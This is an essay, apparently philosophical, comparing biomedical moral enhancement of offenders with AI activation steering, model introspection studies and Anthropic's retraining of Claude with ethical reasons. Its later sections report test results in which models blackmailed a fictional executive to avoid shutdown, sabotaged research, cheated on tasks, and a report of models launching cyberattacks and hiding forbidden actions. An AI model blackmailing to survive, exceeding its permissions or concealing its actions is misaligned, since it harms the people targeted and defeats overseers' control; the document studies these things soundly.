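John Harris argued against proposals to improve people's morals by biological means. Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, defends one such proposal, that people could permissibly use biomedical technology to weaken emotions that work against morality. Harris objects that such treatments act "directly on the mainsprings of action" and remove the thought that might come between an impulse and an act. This is an odd objection to the calming spray, because a man who hits someone the moment he hears laughter is already acting without thought. As Douglas points out, weakening that impulse may leave him more room to think.

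The philosopher Robert Sparrow is more concerned with the relationship between the people involved. In a passage that Douglas quotes, Sparrow says that a teacher must be ready to justify what she teaches with reasons that the student should accept. The student may also answer with an argument good enough to change the teacher's mind. This makes them equals, even if the student can't think of an answer at the time. A drug can work without the person who gives it having to justify it to the recipient. In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Sparrow also doubts that changing people's feelings should be called moral enhancement, because alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana could then make people more moral.

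Shaw (2014) objects mainly to interventions that instil particular values, because they would treat an offender as an object or, in a comparison Douglas quotes, as a puppet or a robot. On this view, strengthening an ability such as self-control may be acceptable.

Sparrow gives the best account of why the literature class is better than the spray. A prisoner can tell the teacher that the novel is sentimental and its victim unconvincing, and she has to answer him. But this account also counts against painting the walls green, because the paint can work without the superintendent having to defend it. She could tell the prisoners why she chose green, but that would not distinguish the paint from the spray, which she could also explain.

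Prisons can also calm people with daylight, better food and doors that don't slam, and it would be strange to apologise for any of these. That makes it harder to accept that the green paint is even slightly wrong. A more plausible view is that bypassing reasoning is wrong when the state does it instead of giving someone reasons it owes them, or does it to change what they value. The state plausibly owes a man convicted of assault an account of why he should not hit people, but a superintendent can give him that account and paint the corridor as well. On this view, using the spray instead of the class is worse than using it alongside the class.

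### Whether compulsory treatment sends an insult

Shaw also objects that compulsory neurocorrectives, however they work, always express disrespect for offenders and are therefore wrong. In *The Expressivist Objection to Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives*, De Marco and Douglas (2021) reply by asking what the insulting message is supposed to be. They count treatment as disrespectful if it expresses something both negative and false about the offender.

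Giving an offender a drug that weakens sexual urges implies at most that he responds badly to certain reasons about sex in certain situations, not that he cannot respond to reasons at all. That narrower message may be true of some repeat offenders. De Marco and Douglas add that even if a true message could be disrespectful, talking therapy sends much the same one, because its purpose is to repair the same fault.

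Or the message might be that nobody needs to listen to him. De Marco and Douglas answer that he has already had a trial and perhaps an appeal. The state could also try courses before drugs, let him influence which drug he takes and how often, and consider his objections before deciding whether to treat him at all. He wouldn't fully control the outcome, but offenders don't fully control fines or courses either. Still, letting him choose between a tablet and an injection doesn't show that anyone has taken seriously his claim that he needs neither. Considering his objections before deciding whether to treat him is a better answer, especially if they sometimes change the decision.

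The message might instead be that his crime has weakened his rights so far that the state may now interfere with his body and mind. De Marco and Douglas argue that if this message is true, it does not misrepresent him, and if it is false, a critic has to show that the treatment would violate his rights even if it insulted nobody. That violation would already make the treatment wrong, so the critic would not need the insult to condemn it.

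Shaw could reply by appealing to history. On her view, an act can take its meaning from the practice it belongs to. Some states have surgically castrated offenders by force, so a modern injection might imply that the offender has no rights over his body. De Marco and Douglas answer that prisons once used stocks and balls and chains, yet house arrest does not carry that meaning today.

Shaw also compares repeated treatment with harassment. Giving one person ten unwanted gifts seems worse than giving ten people one each, so monthly injections might together be insulting even if no single injection is. De Marco and Douglas reply that the same dilemma applies to the whole series, since whatever the series implies about the man's rights is either true or false.

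The dilemma shows that an insult of this kind cannot make an otherwise permissible treatment wrong. But if a forced injection already violates a man's rights, implying that he has no such rights could make the wrong worse. Even so, the expressive objection cannot distinguish drugs from courses, because a court that orders either implies that something about the offender needs fixing.

### From painted walls back to therapy

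None of these arguments shows that the spray is as acceptable as therapy. Douglas compares the spray with green walls, warns against drawing general conclusions, and concedes that the literature class is plausibly better than the spray. A reader could agree with everything he says about the walls and still reject the parity argument, because a thinking-skills course looks much more like the literature class than like green walls.

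Anyone who argues that neurointerventions are morally on a par with therapy therefore also has to claim that courses work partly by drill and reward, and so bypass reasoning too. The thinking-skills course described earlier gives this claim some support, since its participants rehearse as well as argue.

One way to test a technique is to ask whether the change it produces would survive if the reason behind it turned out to be bad. The man from the dinner queue might stay calm because the group has convinced him that laughter behind him is usually about something else. If he learned that the two men really had been mocking him, he would lose that reason to be calm. If he stays calm because he has rehearsed a pause 50 times, he will probably still pause after learning the truth. The calming spray would also keep working.

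| Technique | What changes him | Whether it engages his reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning a belief | He realises that laughter is poor evidence of mockery | Yes |
| Pointing out consequences | He realises that a punch could cost him his release date | Yes, about what to do, though not about whether violence is wrong |
| Role-play | He finds out how others react, and laughter begins to bother him less | Partly: he can assess what he finds out, but getting used to laughter takes no thought |
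| Rehearsing a pause | Repetition makes the pause automatic | Partly: he can have a reason to practise, but repetition forms the habit |
| Thought stopping | He interrupts a thought until it comes less often | Hardly, after someone has explained the exercise |
| Credits for attending | He wants to go home sooner | Yes, about whether to attend, but not about violence |
| Praise from the leader | He learns what she thinks of his conduct, or staying calm simply comes to feel good | Sometimes |

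Rewards are the hardest to classify. A man who attends to earn credits is reasoning well, but the credits give him a reason to sit in the room or say the right thing, not evidence that his beliefs about respect are mistaken. A leader's praise may make him reconsider what he did if he respects her judgement, but if he has merely come to enjoy her smile, it trains him whether or not she is right.

It seems better to keep the narrow idea of a reason, on which a person must be able to weigh the reason and reject it. A supporter of drugs might try to widen this idea. Neil Levy has argued that even a cafeteria display gives people reasons, because putting vegetables at eye level implicitly recommends them. But Ivanković reports Douglas's reply that a spray which made vegetables attractive could then count as a recommendation too, and says he sees no obvious answer to it. If Douglas is right, the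 wide idea would count both the calming spray and nearly every technique on the course as engaging reasoning.

So the further claim is partly true, because parts of a course would work much the same whether or not the reasons for them were good. But a drill, unlike a spray, needs the man's cooperation. He has to stand up, turn round and rehearse the pause, and he knows what it is for. He can ask the leader whether pausing would get him hurt on his wing, and he can stop doing it after he leaves. The difference shrinks if the prison punishes him for sitting out, because a habit may form even in someone who rehearses only to avoid trouble.

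It is also unclear how much of any benefit comes from the drills. In the meta-analysis by Lipsey and colleagues, programmes based on rewards and penalties had weaker results, which is some evidence against the view that courses work by conditioning. But the more successful programmes taught anger control, which can also involve a lot of practice, so the comparison does not show that reasoning produced the better results.

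The mixture of drills and discussion in these courses gives the parity argument less support than its defenders need. People who accept the drills cannot say that it is always wrong to change an offender by a process that bypasses his reasoning. But in a course, someone explains the drills to him and he can argue back. Accepting them therefore makes it easier to defend a drug that he takes alongside a course, but helps much less to defend one that replaces the course, because then nobody has to discuss anything with him.

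### Vomiting as treatment in Iowa

A treatment can also work through experience and learning without involving any discussion. Staff at the Iowa Security Medical Facility, a secure institution for people with psychological disorders, used such a treatment to try to change inmates' behaviour. Two of those inmates, Gary Knecht and Ronald Stevenson, sued, and the Eighth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, set out the facts in *Knecht v. Gillman* (1973).

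Staff drew up rules of behaviour for each inmate. If he broke one, a nurse could inject him with apomorphine, a drug that causes vomiting. The offences could include swearing, lying, talking, not getting up and giving someone a cigarette against orders. The nurse could act on a report from another inmate and did not need to ask a doctor before each injection. Staff took the man to a room containing only a toilet, gave him the injection and made him exercise. He began to vomit within about 15 minutes and continued for between 15 minutes and an hour.

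The idea came from Pavlovian conditioning. If an act is repeatedly followed by something horrible, beginning the act comes to feel horrible too, and the person stops. An inmate could also work out that swearing would make him sick and decide to keep quiet, but the conditioning was meant to work without that reasoning. If it succeeded, he would feel bad when he began to swear, whether or not he thought it was wrong.

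The apomorphine was given to make the man sick, and the experience of being sick was supposed to change his behaviour. In principle, any sufficiently unpleasant experience could have been used instead, so the treatment was not much like the calming spray, even though apomorphine is a drug. On the definitions used so far, the treatment was an indirect intervention that did not engage reasoning, since nobody tried to persuade him that lying was wrong.

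The expert witnesses disagreed about its value. A doctor on the staff said it had changed behaviour in 50% to 60% of cases. Steven Fox, of the University of Iowa, said people who used such methods claimed success in only 20% to 50%. He considered it worse than a controlled beating, because nobody can stop the drug's effects once it is in the body.

The Eighth Circuit held that forcing someone to vomit for a minor breach of the rules was cruel and unusual punishment unless he had knowingly consented, and that calling it treatment made no difference. The judges allowed the injections only with written consent that the inmate could withdraw at any time, a doctor's authorisation for each injection, and a report from a member of the professional staff who had seen the offence. Previously, the facility had not let inmates withdraw their consent.

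The judges relied on the pain of vomiting, the lack of evidence for the drug and the absence of consent. They did not mention bypassing reasoning, which does not seem to have been the worst thing about the treatment. Most prisoners would surely prefer the calming spray, even though it gives them less to think about than the threat of an injection does. The apomorphine programme had little in common with a modern thinking-skills course, but it shows that a treatment can work through what a person experiences and still be disrespectful. A critic would therefore be wrong to allow every psychological method and forbid every drug that acts directly on the brain.

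### Drugs that help a man think

Some drugs might support reasoning. Suppose a man cannot follow a two-hour session because his attention fails after ten minutes, and a safe drug fixes this. The drug is hypothetical, since the best trial of methylphenidate in young prisoners found no such benefit, but attention problems are common among offenders. Holmen (2021), in *Respect, Punishment and Mandatory Neurointerventions*, cites a pooled analysis of 42 studies from 15 countries in which about 26% of adult prisoners and 30% of young offenders had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, roughly ten and five times the respective rates in the general population.

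The drug would improve his attention without giving him a reason to concentrate, and in that narrow sense it bypasses his reasoning as completely as the spray does. But once he can concentrate, he hears the leader ask how he knew the laughter was about him, and he thinks about it. If he changes his mind, he does so because of the question, and the drug has only made him able to consider it.

Holmen uses this kind of case against the philosopher Zachary Hoskins's view that punishment must not undermine an offender's prospects of moral reform. Hoskins holds that people always remain capable of reform, so punishment should not damage their ability or motivation to reflect on what they did. Holmen replies that a drug that improved attention could help offenders reflect, and would then satisfy Hoskins's condition better than a noisy prison does.

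If a drug leaves open what someone will conclude, that is a sign that it assists reasoning. The man with better concentration might decide that the leader is right, but he might also find a flaw in her argument or plan his next burglary more carefully. The state has improved his thinking without choosing his conclusions, which is roughly what Shaw means by strengthening a capacity rather than instilling a value.

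Impulse control is less straightforward, because the same calming spray could assist one prisoner's reasoning and work against another's. If a prisoner hates his temper and has decided to stop fighting, a drug that gives him an extra second before he reacts helps him do what he has decided. If he believes that in prison you have to hit first, the extra second may only help him fight more effectively. A drug that weakens the aggressive impulse itself would probably stop him, but against his own judgement.

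Holmen would allow some drugs that go further. Suppose a brain implant removes one of the three preferences a person was choosing between. Holmen says this does not affect the person's capacity to choose. In the same way, removing a man's sexual preference for children could leave him as rational and autonomous as before. That seems correct about the capacity, but somebody else has decided what he will want, which is the kind of control that worries Sparrow and Shaw. Most people will still think this change worth making, because the preference is so dangerous and he may be desperate to lose it.

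Using drugs to increase motivation is another borderline case. Holmen cites research suggesting that stimulants can make a task seem more interesting, and proposes that they might help offenders who find moral reflection tedious. An offender who took one would still do his own reflecting, but his interest in it would come partly from the drug. This looks more like help than manipulation if the drug only overcomes boredom. It would be more worrying if the drug made everything the programme leader said seem fascinating, since the offender might then accept poor arguments as readily as good ones.

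It can be wrong to force a drug on an offender even if it clearly helps him to reason. The drug enters his body, and he may have thought carefully before refusing it, in which case the court overrides a decision he reached by reasoning.

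## Editing an AI model's activations

Developers of AI models also have to choose between changing behaviour with explanations and altering the model's internal workings directly. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, produces text one word or part of a word at a time. For each one, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers and passes them through dozens of layers, which each recalculate them. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, and they depend on the text. The weights are stored numbers that determine how each layer calculates. Training sets them, and they normally stay the same from one conversation to the next.

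A developer whose chatbot gives hostile replies could change its weights by training it further, perhaps on texts that explain why it should stay calm. Activation editing, also called steering, instead changes the model's activations while it is running and leaves the weights unchanged.

### Finding a direction and adding it

The simplest method compares the activations that two kinds of text produce. Suppose a layer has only three activations, and the developer wants calmer replies.

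1. The developer gives the model two hostile texts and two calm ones, and records the activations at that layer. The hostile texts produce (1, 5, 3) and (3, 3, 1). The calm texts produce (2, 1, 4) and (4, 1, 2).
2. The hostile texts have an average of (2, 4, 2), and the calm ones have an average of (3, 1, 3).
3. Subtracting the hostile average from the calm average gives v = (1, −3, 1). This list of numbers, or vector, is the direction from hostile to calm.
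4. A user sends a new message, and the layer produces h = (2, 4, 1). The developer adds a multiple of v, using the formula h′ = h + αv, where α is the strength of the edit. With α = 0.5, h′ = (2, 4, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −3, 1) = (2.5, 2.5, 1.5).

The next layer receives h′ instead of h and runs as usual. With α = 1, the middle number falls to 1, the calm average. With α = −1, the result is (1, 7, 0), which should make the reply more hostile. With α = 4, the result is (6, −8, 5). This is far from anything the four texts produced, and the later layers may turn it into gibberish.

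Real layers have thousands of activations, and researchers use many more texts, so accidental differences between the texts tend to cancel out. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) added their vectors at one layer about halfway through each model, at every word of the user's message and the reply. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out that a developer can apply, adjust or remove such an edit instantly. This makes the edit easier to undo than a long-acting injection.

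An edit can also affect other behaviour. In the example, adding v changes the first and third numbers as well as the middle one. If later layers use the third number to set the length of a reply, adding v will also make replies longer or shorter. If the calm texts were mostly formal, v would point partly towards formality, and adding it could make replies more formal too.

### Editing personality traits

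In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied this method to personality traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait. It automatically produces two contrasting groups of activations and subtracts one average from the other to get a vector for the trait. Developers can then use the vector to monitor the trait, or subtract it to suppress the trait if the model has picked it up in training.

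Chen and colleagues also proposed "preventative steering", in which developers add the vector for the unwanted trait while they train the model, then remove it before anyone uses the model. Training changes the weights to make the model's output more like the training texts. If the vector already supplies the unwanted trait, training doesn't have to change the weights as much to produce it.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested preventative steering independently in *Inoculation Adapters*. In one of their nine set-ups, they trained a model on reckless advice about extreme sports, written in French. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too, and the aim was to teach the model to answer in French without this wider misbehaviour. Across all nine set-ups, preventative steering ranked in the top two of the four existing methods they tested. Their own method, which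 replaces the vector with a small set of extra weights, did somewhat better on average, but the results varied too much to determine the size of the difference. In general, methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly also taught the model less of what it was meant to learn.

The closest equivalent to the calming spray is in Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, identified vectors for 171 emotion concepts. According to a summary on OpenAI's community forum, steering the model towards "desperate" made it more likely to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, or to cheat on impossible programming tasks. Steering it towards "calm" made both less likely. The tests used invented situations, but they measured the harmful conduct itself, which most of the trials of brain stimulation in offenders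 did not.

### What else an edit changes

An edit can achieve its purpose and still make the model much less accurate. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) compared a commercial tool that edits activations with prompting, or asking for the style in words. They used each method to try to give two Llama models 14 styles, such as humorous or concise, while the models answered 171 multiple-choice exam questions. The tool produced the styles more strongly, but the smaller model answered only 46% of the questions correctly with the edit, compared with 66% when prompted and 64% when left alone. For the larger model, the figures were 73%, 87% and 86%.

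The damage depended on the style. The smaller model answered 61% of questions correctly when steered to be concise, 32% when steered to be humorous, and 25% when steered to be "educational", which is about what guessing among four options would achieve. Its reasoning also became much less coherent. The test used one tool at one strength, so a gentler edit might have done less harm.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison of 23 methods on two fairly small models. They measured how clearly each method brought a chosen concept into the replies, and how it affected other abilities such as mathematics and resistance to harmful requests. The table gives some results for the smaller model. Another AI model graded the replies, and each measure runs from 0 to 2.

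| Method | Gain in the chosen concept | Loss of relevance to the question | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Further training on examples (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Subtracting averages, as in the worked example | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| A trained edit that varies its strength from word to word | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

Subtracting averages did worse than prompting on all three measures. The trained edit had the largest effect on the concept but also reduced relevance the most. When Yang and colleagues combined the wider set of side effects, no form of activation editing beat prompting on the chosen concept without doing more damage elsewhere. Stronger edits generally caused more side effects, although some weak ones slightly improved unrelated abilities.

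To find out which behaviours change together, Ong and colleagues steered three models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and measured the effect on 67. Each edit significantly changed between 22 and 33 other behaviours on average. A typical side effect shifted a score by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, whereas adding a vector in a random direction shifted scores by about 0.007 points. The side effects therefore came from the particular directions, not from disturbing the model in general.

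Many of these side effects followed one pattern, in which replies became more elaborate or more terse, but others were harder to anticipate. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made replies admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. Developers can't predict such effects from the similarity between two directions alone, because the similarity is the same whichever direction is used for steering. Ong and colleagues developed a better method, which correctly predicted whether an edit would strengthen or weaken another behaviour in 68% to 78% of the larger cases it flagged.

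Such forecasts could help developers avoid the worst edits. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) describes a different method, which searches for the least disruptive change that still moves the activations far enough in the chosen direction. For now, an edit for one trait affects more than that trait, just as the aggression-lowering drug also removed a man's desire for his wife.

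### Whether a model can detect an edit

A man who knowingly takes a drug can ask what it is for and watch for its effects. A model could assess an edit similarly only if it could detect it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could do this. Lindsey told each model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so in half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

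The "thoughts" were vectors for single words. Lindsey made the vector for "bread" by recording the model's activations when someone asked it about bread and subtracting the average for 100 other words. A model edited with this vector tends to start talking about bread, and could then infer the injection from its own reply. Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word.

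Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. None of the publicly released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, though some unreleased versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests gave many false alarms. The injections did not make the models more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, such as whether they were human. So the successes were probably genuine, but they depended heavily on the explanation at the start. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested it had detected the injection in only 2 of 50 trials.

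In another experiment, Lindsey planted a random word in the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the word's vector to the activations from before the reply, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason for it. An edit can therefore interfere with the activations a model uses to judge whether an output was its own.

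### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection experiment with 821 words on two very large open models, Qwen and Llama, whose weights anyone can download. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its usable replies and Llama in 32%. Neither named the right word more than about 14% of the time at any layer. About three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whichever word had been injected. This suggests that the models could detect that something was unusual without reliable access to what it was.

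Neither model gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 trials without an injection for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so false-alarm rates of up to about 10% and 6% remain possible. Injections could also make Qwen agree to absurd suggestions. At one setting, it answered 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It agreed more often that an injection had occurred, so a tendency to say yes does not fully explain those answers.

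*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, used many more trials without an injection. Gemma gave only three false alarms in 972 such trials. A smaller Qwen model reported 61% of injections but named the concept in only 3.3% of trials. It named the concept in 8.7% of trials when the researchers steered it without asking about its thoughts.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked whether models that report injections are detecting the edit itself or just anything unusual. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the message that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Two models that had passed the original test often reported an injection in these trials too. The models still could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart when given a third possible answer, that someone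 had manipulated the text. The researchers could not test the Claude models that Lindsey had used this way, so those might have done better.

Detection also depends on the model's training and what it has just read. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a version of Gemma that had not been trained as an assistant claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In the assistant version, detection rose from 11% to 64% when the researchers removed a direction associated with refusing requests, while false alarms rose from zero to 7%. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found that a Qwen model almost always denied an injection even though its activations contained clear signs of one. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with almost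 no increase in false alarms. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no information about the edit.

A model can sometimes also recover from an edit by reading its own output. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked a large Llama model how to calculate probabilities while steering it towards body positions. It began writing about standing and sitting, stopped, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant answer. The model recovered this way in 3.8% of its replies to questions of this kind, while four smaller models did so in under 1%. Instructing the large model to stop and get back on track whenever it went off topic raised its rate to 14.8%.

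The edit itself seems to make recovery harder. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unedited model the beginning of an off-topic reply, it tried to correct itself more often than the edited model, and nearly always succeeded. They also point out that the model cannot distinguish harmful from helpful steering. It might resist an edit that made it safer just as it resisted one that made it talk about body positions.

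None of these experiments shows a model assessing an edit as a person might assess a drug. A model that correctly reports the word "bread" has identified what someone added, but it has not considered whether adding it was a good idea. The experiments mostly used single words or topics, and detecting a push towards calm or obedience might be harder. Lindsey leaves open whether models can detect injected preferences or behavioural tendencies.

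### The likeness to a neurointervention

Activation editing resembles a neurointervention mainly because it changes the model's replies without giving the model a reason to change them. Suppose a developer adds the calming vector because users have complained about hostile replies, and the complaints turn out to be fake. The vector will keep pushing the replies towards calm, just as the spray would keep calming a prisoner whose anger was justified. It will do the same if a user writes that their kitchen is on fire. The model still processes that message and may reply sensibly, but in the simple method the added vector αv is the same whatever the message contains.

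Unlike an edit to activations, a written instruction can include a reason in the text that the model processes. For example, a developer might write "Stay calm, because users have complained about hostile replies". A later message showing that the complaints were fake, or that there is a fire, can then affect how the model responds to the instruction. It is unclear whether this amounts to weighing a reason, and the same question arises for training on explanations.

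Some newer edits respond to the situation. The trained edit in the table above adjusts its strength according to the model's current activations, so it could in principle be weaker when a kitchen is on fire. But the adjustment still gives the model nothing to accept or reject, so the edit would be more like a drug pump that responds to a patient's pulse than like a conversation.

The likeness does not establish that editing a model is wrong, because it is unsettled whether anyone can wrong a current AI model. Lindsey notes that some theories of consciousness require a system to represent its own mental states, which would make experiments on detection relevant. Other theories require a biological body, in which case the results might not matter. The experiments do not show whether a model has any experiences, and Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from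 them. Even if bypassing a model's reasoning does not wrong the model, a user who gets an incorrect answer because someone steered it to be funny has grounds for complaint.

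## Retraining an AI model with reasons

Developers can make a more lasting change by training a model further, which alters its weights and so affects every later conversation. The training texts may only show the model behaving well, or they may also explain why it should. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches at Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models had sometimes used blackmail in tests.

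The tests gave a model a goal, such as serving American interests, and access to a fictional company's email. In one test, the emails showed that a man named Kyle was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model could accept the shutdown or threaten to expose him. In other tests, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Models that chose blackmail often wrote that it was ethically doubtful but that their goal was too important to abandon.

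Kutasov and colleagues think a gap in the models' safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of it had consisted of ordinary conversations, with no practice in using tools for tasks. In an unfamiliar situation, the models probably fell back on what they had learned from internet text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

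### Refusals with and without reasons

The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests. In every example, the model passed up a chance to act unethically. This training reduced its average rate of misconduct across the three kinds of test only from 22% to 15%.

They then produced new examples by giving the model extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and think carefully about the role of AI. They removed these instructions before training. The model still behaved well in every example, but it more often explained its choice in terms of its values. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3%.

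The most efficient texts, in which the model advised a user who had an ethical dilemma, did not resemble the tests. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to affect without human approval. The model declines to name a figure, asks why an earlier automated response caused a blackout, and suggests ways to make human approval faster.

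| Training texts | Size in millions of tokens (words or parts of words) | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in test-like cases | 30 | 15% |
| The same kind of cases, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | About 85 | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 | About 1% |

In the last step of preparing the texts, Claude compared each reply with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and rewrote the reply to fit it better. When the researchers skipped this step and used the advice as first written, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added training.

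The researchers found similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 examples in each set, so the number of examples does not explain why the replies with ethical reasoning worked better. But those replies may also have differed in tone and care. The experiment therefore shows that fuller, more thoughtful replies are better training material, but only suggests that the reasons caused the improvement.

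The model trained on advice also did best overall on an older automated assessment of many kinds of misconduct. Training directly on test-like cases improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this is risky, because developers lose a useful test while the underlying problem remains.

They do not compare their models with offenders, but the English prison courses raised a similar difficulty. Once a man has learned which answers will satisfy the Parole Board, his answers are weaker evidence of how he will behave at home.

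### Invented documents and stories

In another experiment, researchers taught the model the constitution through invented documents, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, along with stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, yet with a large collection of documents and stories the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The model also learned the facts about the constitution better from documents than from the same material presented as questions and answers.

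Many of the stories described a character's reasons for acting and how it handled criticism or set boundaries. Kutasov and colleagues suspect these signs of good mental health helped, but admit that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. If so, the model may have learned what sort of character to imitate more than why that character was right.

The researchers also worried that a model might memorise the constitution without adopting it. They found that models that recalled it better also gave answers more consistent with it and blackmailed less often, which suggests that they had learned more than the wording. But the models' answers differed depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model.

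### How far the training carries over

The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Anthropic used these methods for its models from Opus 4.5 onwards. But Kutasov and colleagues experimented mostly on small and medium-sized models, tested a limited range of misconduct, and do not fully understand why the methods work. They say the methods cannot replace good reinforcement learning or guarantee safety.

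Anthropic's own researchers became more cautious later that year. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make models act as people intend, often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other models had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

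This makes the successes that Kutasov and colleagues reported in May look less general. It does not contradict their results, since they also found that one kind of training failed to carry over. The sertraline research is a rough parallel, though Lindsey does not draw it. The encouraging pilot scores did not lead to fewer convictions, and an AI model that stops blackmailing invented executives may likewise still do harm on a real network.

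OpenAI is moving in a similar direction. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, around five values. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement for situations that their instructions do not cover. The company is exploring training methods meant to teach models why its principles matter. The Chinese news article *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI's current models do not fully meet the new description.

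Examples that are too easy can teach a principle badly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have answers that several considerations would support anyway, so they do not show what to do in difficult cases. The power-grid question is more useful because the engineer wants both speed and human control, with good reason, and cannot have as much as he wants of both.

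### What training does with an argument

When a developer trains a model on an argument, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in the text. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually comes next more probable. The model cannot reply to the argument before its weights change.

Suppose a training text contains a question about whether to blackmail Kyle, followed by the answer "No". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the only possible answers are "No" and "Yes", and that the model gives each a score of 0.

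1. A standard formula turns scores into probabilities. The probability of "No" is e^(score for No) ÷ (e^(score for No) + e^(score for Yes)), which is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 50%.
2. The training error, or loss, is −ln(0.5) = 0.69. It would be zero if the model had been certain of "No".
3. A training step raises the score for "No" by the step size times (1 − 0.5) and lowers the score for "Yes" by the step size times 0.5. With a step size of 1, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5.
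4. The probability of "No" rises to about 73%, and the loss falls to 0.31.

If the answer in the text had been "Yes", the same steps would have raised the probability of "Yes" to 73%. In a real model, training changes the weights that produce the scores, and it does this for every token, including those in the explanation. The formula doesn't measure whether the explanation is true or whether its conclusion follows, so training on a text that argues blackmail is wrong because Kyle was born on a Tuesday would also make that text more probable.

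Reinforcement learning may not solve this. If the rater, human or automated, misses a flaw in an argument, training will make the model more likely to give that argument.

Sound arguments could still produce better results than unsound ones, even if each training step works the same way whether or not the argument is sound. A model has already learned a lot about the world, and a sound argument may fit better with what it has learned. The model might then apply that argument more widely, whereas it might learn the argument about Tuesday only as a strange thing to write about Kyle.

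People or models can also check the reasons before training starts. In the advice experiment, Sonnet 4 drafted and revised the texts that the researchers then used to train it. But its task was to make the replies fit the constitution, not to decide whether the constitution was right. A prisoner is in a similar position when he writes his own thinking report and knows which answers the course leader will accept, though Kutasov and colleagues do not make this comparison.

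### Whether bad arguments would work as well

Kutasov and colleagues varied how fully and thoughtfully the replies explained good behaviour. They did not compare sound explanations with unsound ones, so their results cannot show whether a model needs good arguments or only serious-sounding ones.

Other results suggest that training can change a model even when the material is false or foolish. Researchers have implanted false facts by training models on invented documents, though this doesn't settle how deeply the models believe them. Training on reckless advice about extreme sports can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. But neither result shows whether a bad argument for good behaviour would work as well as a good one.

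Researchers could test this by writing two sets of texts that recommend the same conduct and match in length, tone and number. One set would give sound reasons, and the other would rely on false premises or conclusions that do not follow. The researchers would train one copy of a model on each set and test both copies in unfamiliar situations. They could then point out the flawed reasoning to the second copy in conversation and see whether its behaviour changed.

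*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) suggests a way to include conversation in the comparison, although its purpose is different. It examines whether a model's statements about its own consciousness or desires could become trustworthy. One proposed test would present a model with claims or studies suggesting that AI systems are, or are not, conscious, and measure how readily its answers changed. Another would train the model on such material and measure how much and how quickly its answers changed.

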